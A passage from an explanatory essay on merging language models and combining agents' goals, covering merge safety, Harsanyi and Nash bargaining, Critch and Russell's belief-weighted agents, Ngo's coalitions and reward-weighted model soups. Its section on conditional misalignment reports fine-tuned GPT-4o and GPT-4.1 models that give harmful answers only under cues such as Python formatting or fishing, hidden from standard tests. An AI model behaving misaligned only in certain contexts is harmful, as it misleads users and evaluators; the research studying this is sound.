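These repairs depend on merging with a model that refuses reliably. A pre-trained base model usually doesn't, and merging towards it has the opposite effect. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), researchers merged the chat versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models in different proportions. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on a test of toxic language fell to around the base model's level, roughly 43 to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, at 60 to 62% for Qwen.

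The paper argues that merging a chat model with its base model adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model and the merge is at least as safe. The point about availability is reasonable for public models. But averaging alone doesn't ensure that the merge is as safe as the base model, since the merge could combine the base model's weaker refusals with the chat model's greater skill at carrying out instructions.

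A single safety test also can't show that a repair has worked. *SafeTune* found that results varied so much between tests that it treats any one of them as an unreliable summary. Song and Zheng add that a merged model may be safe at some levels of ability and unsafe at others, so a good average across tasks isn't enough either.

### What fades

Plain averaging weakens anything that only one parent learned, and the effect grows with the number of parents. Suppose a model shows some behaviour with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is an internal score. In the base model s is −3, and fine-tuning raises it to 3 in one parent but leaves it at −3 in the others. If the score changes in proportion to the weights, averaging has the following effect.

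| Models averaged | Score s | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 95% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 8 | −2.25 | 10% |

Averaging uses the same arithmetic for useful and harmful traits. The trait could be a skill, like the harm grading that nearly vanished from the Gemma merges, or it could be a phone number memorised from private training data, a bias against some group, or a deliberately planted behaviour. Averaging should therefore weaken unwanted traits along with wanted ones, as it probably did in the merges of public models by Hitit and colleagues.

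But fading doesn't reliably remove flaws. A flaw that all the parents share, such as a bias from their common base model, doesn't fade at all. Methods that protect each specialist's distinctive changes also protect its distinctive flaws. TIES keeps a large change in full if no other parent's change conflicts with it, and Reinforced Agent Merging makes it slightly stronger. Subtracting a bias as a task vector is more targeted, but Song and Zheng point out that it first requires fine-tuning a model to show that bias in isolation.

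A faded behaviour may also remain in the weights, like the lost search skill that partly returned in Wang and colleagues' agent. An unwanted behaviour could return in the same way if someone fine-tunes a merged model further.

### Flaws that appear only in some contexts

A model with a low average rate of bad behaviour may behave badly on rare occasions, or it may do so often in one context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the second pattern in models trained on mixed data. They did not merge weights, so their results apply to merging only by analogy.

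Earlier work showed that training a model to write insecure code can also make it lie and give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Researchers later mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture, and asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

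They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o now gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. The helpful conversations had hidden the problem from the standard test without removing it. Training first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations had the same effect.

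The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest normal recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. When the team changed the road trip in "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

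A test that rarely includes the cue will miss such behaviour. If one question in a hundred contains it and the model then misbehaves 31% of the time, the overall rate is only about 0.3%. Weight merging could produce a similar pattern. In the eight-model example, a cue that added 3 to the score would raise the probability of the unwanted behaviour from 10% to 68%. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test merges, so we don't know how often this happens. Rio 3.5's use of its parent's name was similarly easy to miss, because testers saw it only after removing the instruction that began "You are Rio". A safety test of a merged model should therefore include prompts that resemble each parent's training data and report those results separately from the average.

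## What would a fair combination of two agents' goals be?

Suppose the two travel agents, one wanting cheap trips and the other fast ones, hand all their bookings to a single new agent, which needs a rule for choosing between the bus, the train and the flight. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the best-known answer, which is to multiply each party's utility by a fixed weight and add the results. He was writing about ethics and societies, but his theorem applies to any two agents.

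### Harsanyi's theorem

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the theorem's three premises:

- Each party's preferences obey expected utility theory.
- The joint agent's preferences obey it too.
- If every party finds one option at least as good as another, so does the joint agent. If, in addition, some party finds it better, the joint agent prefers it.

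An agent that obeys expected utility theory can give every outcome a number, and it prefers the option with the higher average, weighted by probability. An agent obeys the theory if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It can compare any two options (completeness), and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). No outcome is so good or bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity). Mixing the same chance of a third option into two options doesn't change which of the two it prefers (independence). The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

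From these premises it follows that the joint agent maximises the expected value of

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the parties' utility functions and w₁ and w₂ are fixed positive weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a simple proof. Suppose Ann would like an apple and Bob a strawberry, and compare two coin tosses. One toss decides whether both get their fruit or neither does. The other decides which of them gets it. Ann has a 50% chance of her apple either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of his strawberry, so neither minds which toss they use. By the third premise, the joint agent can't mind either:

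½U(both) + ½U(neither) = ½U(only Ann) + ½U(only Bob)

If U(neither) is 0, then U(both) = U(only Ann) + U(only Bob), so the joint agent's utility is the sum of a term for Ann and a term for Bob. When only Ann's outcome varies, Bob is indifferent and the joint agent has to rank the options as Ann does. Its utility for her outcomes must then be a fixed multiple of hers, and that multiple is her weight.

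The proof also shows that the joint agent can't care whether Ann and Bob are treated alike, because Bob's strawberry adds the same amount whether or not Ann has her apple.

### Where the weights come from

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derives weighted sums in a different way, assuming only that the parties want a Pareto-optimal policy, one that nobody can improve for one party without making the other worse off. Each policy is a point on a graph, with one party's expected utility on each axis. The joint agent can also pick between policies at random, which adds every point on the straight lines between them. The resulting shape has no dents, so every Pareto-optimal policy, which lies on its outer edge, maximizes a weighted sum of the two utilities for some pair of weights.

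Suppose the travel agents' utilities are as follows.

| | Agent that wants cheap trips | Agent that wants fast trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 1 | 0 |
| Train | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Flight | 0 | 1 |

If the cheap-trip agent has weight w and the other has 1 − w, the totals are w for the bus, 0.7 for the train and 1 − w for the flight. The joint agent takes the bus if w is above 0.7, the flight if w is below 0.3, and the train in between. If the train were worth only 0.4 to each agent, the joint agent would never take it, whatever the weights. Tossing a coin between the bus and the flight would give each agent an expected utility of 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 they would get from the train.

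Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and giving both parties the same weight isn't necessarily fair. As Greaves explains, an agent's preferences determine its utility function only up to the choice of zero and unit. Multiplying all of the cheap-trip agent's utilities by ten doesn't change its preferences, but would make equal weights heavily favour the bus.

The parties therefore have to bargain over the weights. In 1950, John Nash proposed a solution that doesn't depend on the units. It picks the option with the largest product of the two parties' gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. If both travel agents would get 0 without a deal, it picks the train, where the product is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

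Now suppose the cheap-trip agent could get 0.6 on its own. The train then gives it a gain of only 0.1, and the product of the two agents' gains is 0.07. A lottery with a one-third chance of the bus and a two-thirds chance of the train is better, with gains of about 0.2 and 0.47 and a product of 0.093. A weighted sum can produce this lottery with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, at which the bus and the train tie. The cheap-trip agent gets a larger weight only because it could get more on its own.

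That is not necessarily fair. A party can also improve its position by threatening to make the other's fallback worse, and it is hard to distinguish bargaining from extortion.

### A case for tossing a coin

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes two AIs that can't agree to merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, because the AI whose goal is less likely to succeed would refuse. One AI gets 1 util (a unit of utility) if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other gets the same payoff for staples. They can't both succeed, but they can both fail, by fighting a ruinous war or by converting half the universe each.

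Suppose a merged agent would have a 90% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it tried, and a 91% chance of reaching the staple target. With equal weights, it always makes staples because they have the higher chance of success. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it won't agree to the merger. Raising the weight on paperclips to just over 0.503 reverses the problem, because the merged agent then always makes paperclips.

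Both AIs might accept a coin toss, which would give each about a 45% chance of success. But an agent that maximises expected utility can never prefer the toss to both outcomes, because the value of the toss is the average of their values. If the two goals are weighted so that they tie exactly, the merged agent would be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing an outcome directly. Dai concludes that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational agent yet agree to merge into one that is irrational by the standard theory.

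A common reply is that they should toss the coin first and then build an agent that pursues the winner's goal. Whichever agent they build obeys expected utility theory, and chance only affects which one they build. Critch allows for this by giving the joint agent a random number at the start, which it uses to pick a policy that it then keeps. This is like the ensemble that picks one model for the whole run, and it avoids wasting effort by switching between plans.

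The chances don't have to be equal. An AI that expects to win a war 30% of the time should accept any merger that gives its goal more than a 30% chance, so Dai's figure of nearly 50% fits only AIs of roughly equal strength.

### Should a joint agent obey the independence axiom?

Tossing the coin first solves the problem only if the parties are satisfied once the toss is over. Some philosophers and economists think a group should be able to value the fairness of the toss itself. Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. If two people want the same indivisible prize equally, giving each a 50% chance seems better than handing it to one of them, but the independence axiom rules out that preference. Greaves notes that critics have doubted whether the axioms apply to judgements about a whole group, even if they apply to individuals.

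The researcher Scott Garrabrant rejects the axiom for similar reasons. His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would choose Boston. But Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would much prefer to either city, and they agree to move there if he gets it. Since the plan already favours Bob so strongly, they decide to move to Atlanta if he doesn't.

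This violates independence, because adding the same 80% chance of California to both options reversed the couple's choice between Atlanta and Boston. Garrabrant's alternative, geometric rationality, calculates each member's expected utility under a plan, then takes the geometric mean across members. With equal weights, this ranks plans the same way as multiplying the expected utilities. The following numbers reproduce the couple's choices.

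| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob's utility | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Without California, the product of Alice's and Bob's utilities is 4 for Atlanta and 8 for Boston, so the couple chooses Boston. With an 80% chance of California, falling back on Atlanta gives Alice an expected utility of 2.4 and Bob 8.2, for a product of 19.7. Falling back on Boston gives them 2 and 8.8, for a product of 17.6, so the couple chooses Atlanta as its fallback. If they maximized the equal-weight sum of their utilities instead, they would choose Boston in both cases.

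The same rule explains the coin toss in Dai's example. If the merged agent always makes staples, the paperclip AI's expected utility is 0, and so is the product. With a toss, the product is about 0.2, so tossing ranks higher under the rule.

*On The Independence Axiom* recounts the usual defence of the axioms, which is that anyone who violates them can lose money through a series of trades that each look attractive. Suppose Bob doesn't get the job. Alice and Bob would choose Boston over Atlanta if they were starting afresh, so a trader could charge them a penny to switch their plan. They would have paid for something they could have chosen for free at the start.

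Garrabrant replies that the couple wouldn't pay. They agreed on Atlanta as part of a plan that also gave Bob a good chance of California, and they stick to the plan after that chance is gone. This protects them from the trader, but only if Bob accepts that a chance he had and lost still counts against him.

Critics explained the couple's behaviour in other ways. One suggested making utility depend on whether Bob got the job, so that "Atlanta after losing California" is a different outcome from plain Atlanta. That would restore expected utility theory, but the agent's values would then have to include the history of its bargain. Another pointed out that Bob could compensate Alice, leaving both better off. Garrabrant's example assumes they have no efficient way to do this, since a decision about where to live is too large to offset with small favours. A third objected that the couple has a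 decision procedure, which needn't be as consistent as a preference.

Independence is also controversial for individuals. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* gives the standard objection that independence conflicts with some choices that seem rational. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires people who prefer the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too.

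### When the parties have different beliefs

In Dai's other example, two AIs want the same kind of thing but disagree about the facts. They find a safe with a combination lock, and each try costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils and the best alternative use of $1 at 2 utils. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is.

If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils from trying its own guess, which is more than 2, so both try. If they merge into an agent with the average of their beliefs, that agent gives each guess a probability of about 0.45. A try is worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 utils to it, so it leaves the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

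Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, work out what a joint agent should do instead. Their example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. But a robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving her the whole cake is worth 30r, halving it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth 30(1 − r). None of these values depends on the colour, so the robot has no reason to consider it. Critch and Russell show that every policy with fixed weights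 is worse than this plan for at least one of them.

Their theorem, which Critch first published on his own, covers every Pareto-optimal policy for parties with different beliefs. At each step, the joint agent chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

P₁(observations) is the probability, under party 1's original beliefs, of everything the agent has seen so far, given the agent's own actions. E₁[U₁] is party 1's expected utility from the action, using party 1's beliefs after updating them on those observations. The joint agent therefore judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, rather than averaging the parties' beliefs, and gives more weight to whichever party has predicted better.

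Suppose two parties start with equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to rain tomorrow. If it rains, their weights are multiplied to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, then rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25. If it stays dry, the new weights are 0.125 and 0.875. After two rainy days with the same forecasts, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

Both parties accept this beforehand because each expects to predict better. The party that forecasts rain expects its weight to average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.69. The other expects 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875, which is also 0.69. Each thinks it will probably end up with more than half the weight, though only one can. Critch and Russell compare this to settling a bet.

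The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, and the proof uses this. In the proof, an imaginary weighted coin toss decides whether the world works as party 1 thinks and party 1's utility function applies, or as party 2 thinks and party 2's applies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if it is the best policy for a single agent that hasn't seen the coin. Each observation gives that agent evidence about how the coin landed, so it updates the probabilities of the two outcomes, which are the parties' weights. If the parties have the same beliefs, no observation favours either outcome, so the weights stay fixed and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

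With this rule, the two AIs at the safe can merge. If each AI keeps whatever its own guess opens, each expects, by its own beliefs, a value of 2.7 from trying both guesses, compared with 2 from leaving the safe alone.

The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, even though someone's willingness to bet against you is often a reason to change your mind. It also assumes that whoever loses the bet keeps to the deal, even though they would then rather cancel it.

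### Is it right to act on an agreement between conflicting beliefs?

In the cake example, one person ends up with a utility of 30 and the other with 0, whatever the colour, whereas sharing would have given them a total of 40. Similarly, the two tries at the safe use up 4 utils in total, but the AIs can gain at most 3 between them if only one can have the contents. In both cases, the parties agree on a plan only because at least one of them is badly mistaken.

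Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler illustrate this with a duel that two gentlemen both want to fight because each is at least 85% sure of winning. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each man, not fighting 0 and dying −5. A man who is 85% sure of winning has an expected utility of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 from the duel, so both prefer to fight. Critch and Russell's rule would allow the duel. An agent that averaged their beliefs would give each man a 50% chance of winning and an expected utility of −2, so it would reject the duel.

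Economists call such agreement "spurious unanimity" because disagreements about values and about facts have cancelled out. Mongin (2017) argues that a group has no good reason to respect it. He thinks the principle that a group should prefer whatever all its members prefer is far too broad when they can disagree about probabilities.

Choosing the weights more carefully can't avoid the problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) summarises results going back to 1979, showing that a group with one utility function and one set of probabilities can follow every unanimous preference and still give weight to all its members' tastes only if the members share the same beliefs. When beliefs differ, Critch and Russell keep unanimity and give up the single set of probabilities. The main alternative is to follow unanimous preferences only where the members'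 tastes don't conflict. The group then takes a weighted sum of their utilities and, separately, a weighted average of their probabilities.

Members who are unsure of their probabilities may find it easier to agree. Suppose each member has a range of probabilities and prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good across the whole range. The group can then respect unanimous preferences and everyone's tastes as long as at least one assignment of probabilities falls within every member's range.

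Kurata and Nakamura show that members can spuriously agree about what they are unable to conclude, even when they share the same range of probabilities. Suppose a reform would give Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one situation, and the reverse in another, while the status quo gives both of them 0. Both think the first situation has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8, Ann expects 24 − 14 = 10 from the reform, so she can't conclude that the status quo is at least as good. At 0.2, Bob also expects 10, so he can't conclude it either. A group that respected their shared doubt couldn't prefer the status quo. But the reform gives them a total of −40 in either situation, so an equal-weight sum favours the status quo at every probability.

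The better approach depends on what the joint agent is for. A government deciding whether to allow duels can reasonably overrule two men who can't both be right. But two agents that are free to reject a merger will judge it by their own beliefs, and neither has any reason to accept an average that it thinks is wrong.

### Ngo's case for a coalition

Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the work that treats model soups as a form of training, thinks a weighted sum of two agents' goals is the wrong model for a merged agent. In his example, Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. The joint agent gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care how the cake is divided, and the smallest incentive could make it give everything to either one.

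Tossing a coin to decide who gets the cake is fair, but the loser has a strong reason to break the deal. More fundamentally, Ngo objects that nothing in the merged agent protects Alice's interests or Bob's separately. They might want it to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum can't include that value. This makes merging risky when they can't foresee every situation the joint agent will face. Alice and Bob also have a reason to lie about their utilities, since someone who claims to suffer terribly without cake might get more of it.

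His alternative is to bargain over a procedure for making decisions. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each party does best by following it honestly. In the classic example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. The cutter can secure half by cutting evenly, and the chooser can always take the piece that looks larger, so neither has to trust what the other claims to want.

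Ngo calls the result coalitional agency, and he suggests three mechanisms for a coalition that has to handle many kinds of decisions:

- **Prediction markets for beliefs.** Members buy and sell shares in claims about the world, so those who predict well gain influence. Ngo takes Critch's result as a sign that bargaining would lead to something similar.
- **Auctions for actions.** Members bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward it earns, so a member that exaggerates its plan's value pays too much.
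- **Votes for values.** The coalition draws one ballot at random and follows it, so a member with 30% of the votes gets its way 30% of the time.

Each of these gives members a kind of control that they keep even in situations nobody considered when making the deal. One critic questioned the auctions because a member might overbid now to mislead the others and profit later. Ngo describes the whole proposal as tentative.

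Others defended the weighted sum. If Alice values every slice equally, she should be happy to get no cake half the time in return for slightly more than twice as much the other half. An agent that is indifferent between Alice and Bob can then benefit both by giving cake to whichever of them takes fewer resources to supply. Suppose it has 100 units of resources a day. On half the days a cake for Alice takes 1 unit and a cake for Bob takes 2, and on the other half this is reversed. Each of them averages 37.5 cakes a day if the agent uses 50 units on each of them every day, but 50 if it uses all 100 on whoever's cake takes 1 unit that day.

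Most agents value extra cake less as they get more of it, and for them maximizing a weighted sum divides the cake. If utility is the square root of an agent's share, equal weights give each agent half, while weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give them about 69% and 31%. The outer edge of Critch's graph is curved for these agents, so small changes in the weights produce small changes in the division. The edge is straight when every slice counts equally, and a coin toss is useful in that case.

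The critics mainly argue that the parties should want a Pareto-optimal merger whatever their tastes, since otherwise both could do better. If the parties share beliefs, every such merger maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. They can bargain over the weights or, where the Pareto frontier is straight, over the odds of a random draw that picks the weights. On this view, Ngo's example shows only that the parties may need to choose at random.

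Ngo accepts these points about ideal bargaining but thinks the approach fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. He adds that Harsanyi's theorem requires one weighted sum, so even choosing randomly between several sums departs from it. More importantly, he is asking what existing agents can build out of themselves. If each spouse in a marriage makes some of the decisions, their choices will sometimes clash, which isn't Pareto-optimal. They could avoid this by having one spouse promise to give full weight to the other's wishes and then make every decision, but the other would have to trust someone who no longer had any reason to keep that promise. Ngo expects most parties to keep some power and accept the inefficiency, much as democracies do.

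Both sides may be right about different situations. The cake example alone doesn't rule out weighted sums, because the critics' replies hold when the parties know each other's utilities and can't back out. Ngo's argument is stronger when the parties have to guess at each other's aims or can break the deal. How far AI systems could overcome those obstacles is a separate question.

Another critic argued that a coalition would be unstable, since its members might pick a leader at random. Ngo replied that this is usually far from Pareto-optimal. If two people each have a utility equal to the square root of their share of a cake, tossing a coin for the whole cake gives each an expected utility of 0.5, while splitting it equally gives each about 0.71.

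Lee, Kondor and Ngo formalise some of these ideas in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent each agent as a set of probabilities for outcomes, and the agent's score for an outcome is the logarithm of its probability. They combine agents with a weighted geometric mean, like the one that made the two travel agents favour the train. They prove that a plain average of the probabilities can never leave every member strictly better off, and that no combination can when there are only two possible outcomes. With three or more outcomes, the geometric mean can make every member strictly better off.

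## Does mixing models produce a compromise between their goals?

Lee, Kondor and Ngo studied the geometric mean as an abstract way to combine agents, but it also applies to many language models. Developers train these models by a method whose ideal result has a simple formula, and the geometric mean of two policies trained this way is exactly the best policy for a weighted sum of their goals.

### From probabilities to goals

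A model that maximises an imperfect measure of quality too eagerly ends up giving worse answers. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let p₀ be the base model's policy, p the new policy and y a complete answer. Training then maximises

Σ p(y) × r(y) − b × KL(p‖p₀)

where r is the reward, b sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p has moved from p₀:

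KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(y) × log(p(y)/p₀(y))

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as p gives more probability to answers that p₀ makes unlikely. The best policy is

p\*(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the first expression, which becomes b × log Z − b × KL(p‖p\*). Only the second term depends on p, and it is smallest when p = p\*.

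Now take two policies trained from the same base model with the same penalty, p₁ for the reward r₁ and p₂ for r₂. If the shares w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, then

p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂ ∝ p₀(y) × e^((w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y))/b)

The right side is the formula for the best policy, with a weighted sum of the two rewards in place of the single reward. Anyone who has both policies can therefore compute the policy that training on Harsanyi's weighted sum would ideally produce, even without knowing either reward. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to steer language models during text generation.

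Suppose agents A and B divide a cake, and either one of them gets all of it or each gets half. The base policy gives each of these three outcomes a probability of 1/3, and b = 1. Each agent's reward is 3.40 for the whole cake, 2.94 for half and 0 for none.

| | All for A | Half each | All for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's policy | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| B's policy | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
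| Geometric mean | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

Averaging the agents' policies is equivalent to tossing a coin to decide whose policy to use. It gives each agent an expected reward of 2.17, while the geometric mean gives each 2.49 because it makes sharing the cake more likely.

This works because both agents like half a cake nearly as much as a whole one. If they valued every slice equally, with rewards of 3.40 for a whole cake, 1.70 for half and 0 for none, the equal-weight sum would be the same for every outcome. The geometric mean would then give each outcome a probability of 1/3, as the base policy does. Ngo objects to this indifference in weighted sums.

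### What the result depends on

The size of each model's penalty affects how much its goal counts. If A trained with half of B's penalty, A's reward would count twice as much as B's in the combined policy. Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the units of utility. Here the training settings determine them, even if nobody considered fairness when choosing those settings.

If the base models differ, the geometric mean of the trained policies is still optimal for the weighted sum, but the penalty is measured from the geometric mean of the two base policies, which may not be a starting point anyone wanted.

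Training also has to reach the best policy, but real training only approximates it. Shi and colleagues prove that the combined policy falls short of the optimum by at most 2e^C × L, where L is the largest error in the log-probability of any answer and C limits how far the policies are from the base model. Large errors on a few rare answers are therefore enough to weaken the guarantee.

Without a suitable penalty, the compromise can be impossible to find. Suppose one travel agent always chooses the bus and another always chooses the flight. A train and a ferry are also available, and one of them would serve both agents' goals fairly well while the other would serve neither. The agents' policies are the same whichever one it is, so combining them can't reveal which to choose. Shi and colleagues prove that any method that uses only the trained policies can fail in this way. A suitable penalty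 solves the problem because it leaves some probability on each agent's other options, and those probabilities show how well each option serves that agent's goal.

The most serious practical difficulty is that the result applies to complete answers, but language models write one token at a time. Suppose the first token in the cake example decides whether to share, and the second decides who gets the cake if they don't. Both agents give sharing a probability of 0.38, so the geometric mean for the first token is also 0.38. They disagree symmetrically on the second token, so when they don't share, each gets the cake half the time. Each agent therefore has a 0.31 chance of getting the whole cake, and the chance of sharing is 0.38, the same as with the coin toss.

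The gain disappears because the first token is chosen without accounting for the dispute that follows it. Always picking the most likely token would mean never sharing the cake, since both agents give "don't share" a probability of 0.62. Shi and colleagues' method picks the most likely token at each step because comparing all possible answers is infeasible, and they acknowledge that this may reduce performance.

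### From averaged outputs to averaged weights

When the parents' weights are close together, averaging them has roughly the same effect as averaging the parents' logits, so it approximates the geometric mean of their probabilities for each token. The two kinds of averaging match exactly if the parents differ only in a final linear layer that computes the logits.

However, Shi and colleagues prove that for some networks and rewards, no average of the parents' weights gives the best policy for the weighted sum of their rewards. Even when a good average exists, each parent's share in it may differ from the weight someone wants to give that parent's goal.

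Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show this with a model that has only two weights, x and y. The two rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best weights are (1, 1) for the first reward and (3, −1) for the second, and their average is (2, 0). But the second reward is four times as sensitive to y, so the best compromise is (2, −0.6), where the mean of the two rewards is −2.6, compared with −3.5 at the plain average. Averaging by importance, as Fisher-weighted merging does, would give (2, −0.6) in this example.

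Xie and colleagues instead train each parent on a mixture of the rewards. With mixtures of 60:40 and 40:60, the average of the parents is about (2, −0.58), very close to the best compromise. But each parent has already learned most of the compromise before they are averaged. The method suits a developer who controls the training and wants an adjustable model, but it can't merge two finished agents that each learned only one goal.

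### Compromises between qualities of an answer

*Rewarded soups* was an early test of whether weight averaging works for different goals. Its researchers trained one model for each reward, all from the same pre-trained network, then averaged their weights in various proportions. They set out two working hypotheses. One is that for every reward k,

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λₙR_k(θₙ)

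where R_k(θ) is the average reward that a model with weights θ earns. The right side is what a lottery between the parents would earn, so the merge has to serve every goal at least as well as picking a parent at random. The second hypothesis is stronger. It holds that by varying the shares λ, one can reach all the Pareto-optimal trade-offs.

The team could test the second hypothesis only against models trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards, because nobody knows the true limit. In one experiment, two language models learned to summarise news, one rewarded for completeness and the other for factual accuracy. Merging them in different proportions gave a trade-off curve similar to that of the directly trained models. The area between the curve and an ideal point (smaller is better) was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for direct training. For summaries of Reddit posts, merging did slightly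 better than direct training, with an area of 1.176 compared with 1.186.

Merging also worked for a simulated humanoid learning to walk. One policy was rewarded only for speed, and the other for speed minus a penalty for strong movements. Merged policies balanced speed and gentle movement better than choosing randomly between the two original policies would, although a policy trained directly for the middle setting did slightly better. In the experiments on image captions and image generation, merging did best relative to direct training when the rewards were most alike.

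Averaging the weights of reward models, which researchers tried in 2024, makes their scores more reliable. These models all learn to score answers by the same preferences, so there are no conflicting goals to reconcile.

Shi and colleagues compared weight averaging with their method of combining models' outputs. With equal shares for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, combining outputs gave a 12.8% higher overall reward than averaging weights. Direct training still found better balances between harmlessness and humour. The two combination methods differed most when one model had a negative share. With shares of 5 for a helpful model and −4 for a safer one, combining outputs produced fluent, dangerous answers, while averaging weights produced only the word "Start", repeated. A model trained towards a goal therefore contains enough information to pursue the opposite goal, but weight arithmetic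 may not recover it.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested how well merging models trained for different compromises approximates a model trained for a compromise between them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model at six settings, giving helpfulness a weight of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 and harmlessness the rest. For an intermediate setting such as 0.3, they averaged the models trained at 0.2 and 0.4 and compared the result with a model trained directly at 0.3. The alternative to averaging was to use the nearest existing model. The table shows the average distance from the directly trained model's scores, excluding the setting 0.5.

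| Method | Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap | Mean of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 | 1.69 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 | 2.40 |

Merging came closest to the directly trained model overall, but at 0.9 its helpfulness was far from that model's. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. They also merged only neighbouring models, whose goals were already nearly the same.

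### Removing the conflict first

Plain averaging is less reliable when the parent models' goals conflict more. In *VC-Soup*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. They suspected that merging works less well because the better answer by one value is often the worse answer by another, so they removed such pairs before training.

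For each pair of answers, the method measures how much better the chosen answer is on each value, using reward models whose scores it puts on a common scale. With two values and gaps g₁ and g₂, the consistency score is

(g₁ + g₂) / √(2(g₁² + g₂²))

If the chosen answer is better by 1 on both values, the score is 1. If it is better by 2 on helpfulness but worse by 1 on harmlessness, the score is about 0.32, so a threshold of 0.7 removes the pair. The team then trained one model per value on the remaining pairs and averaged their weights.

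| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| Trained for helpfulness | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Plain merge of these two | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Trained for helpfulness, filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Trained for harmlessness, filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Merge of the two filtered models | 2.20 | 0.57 |

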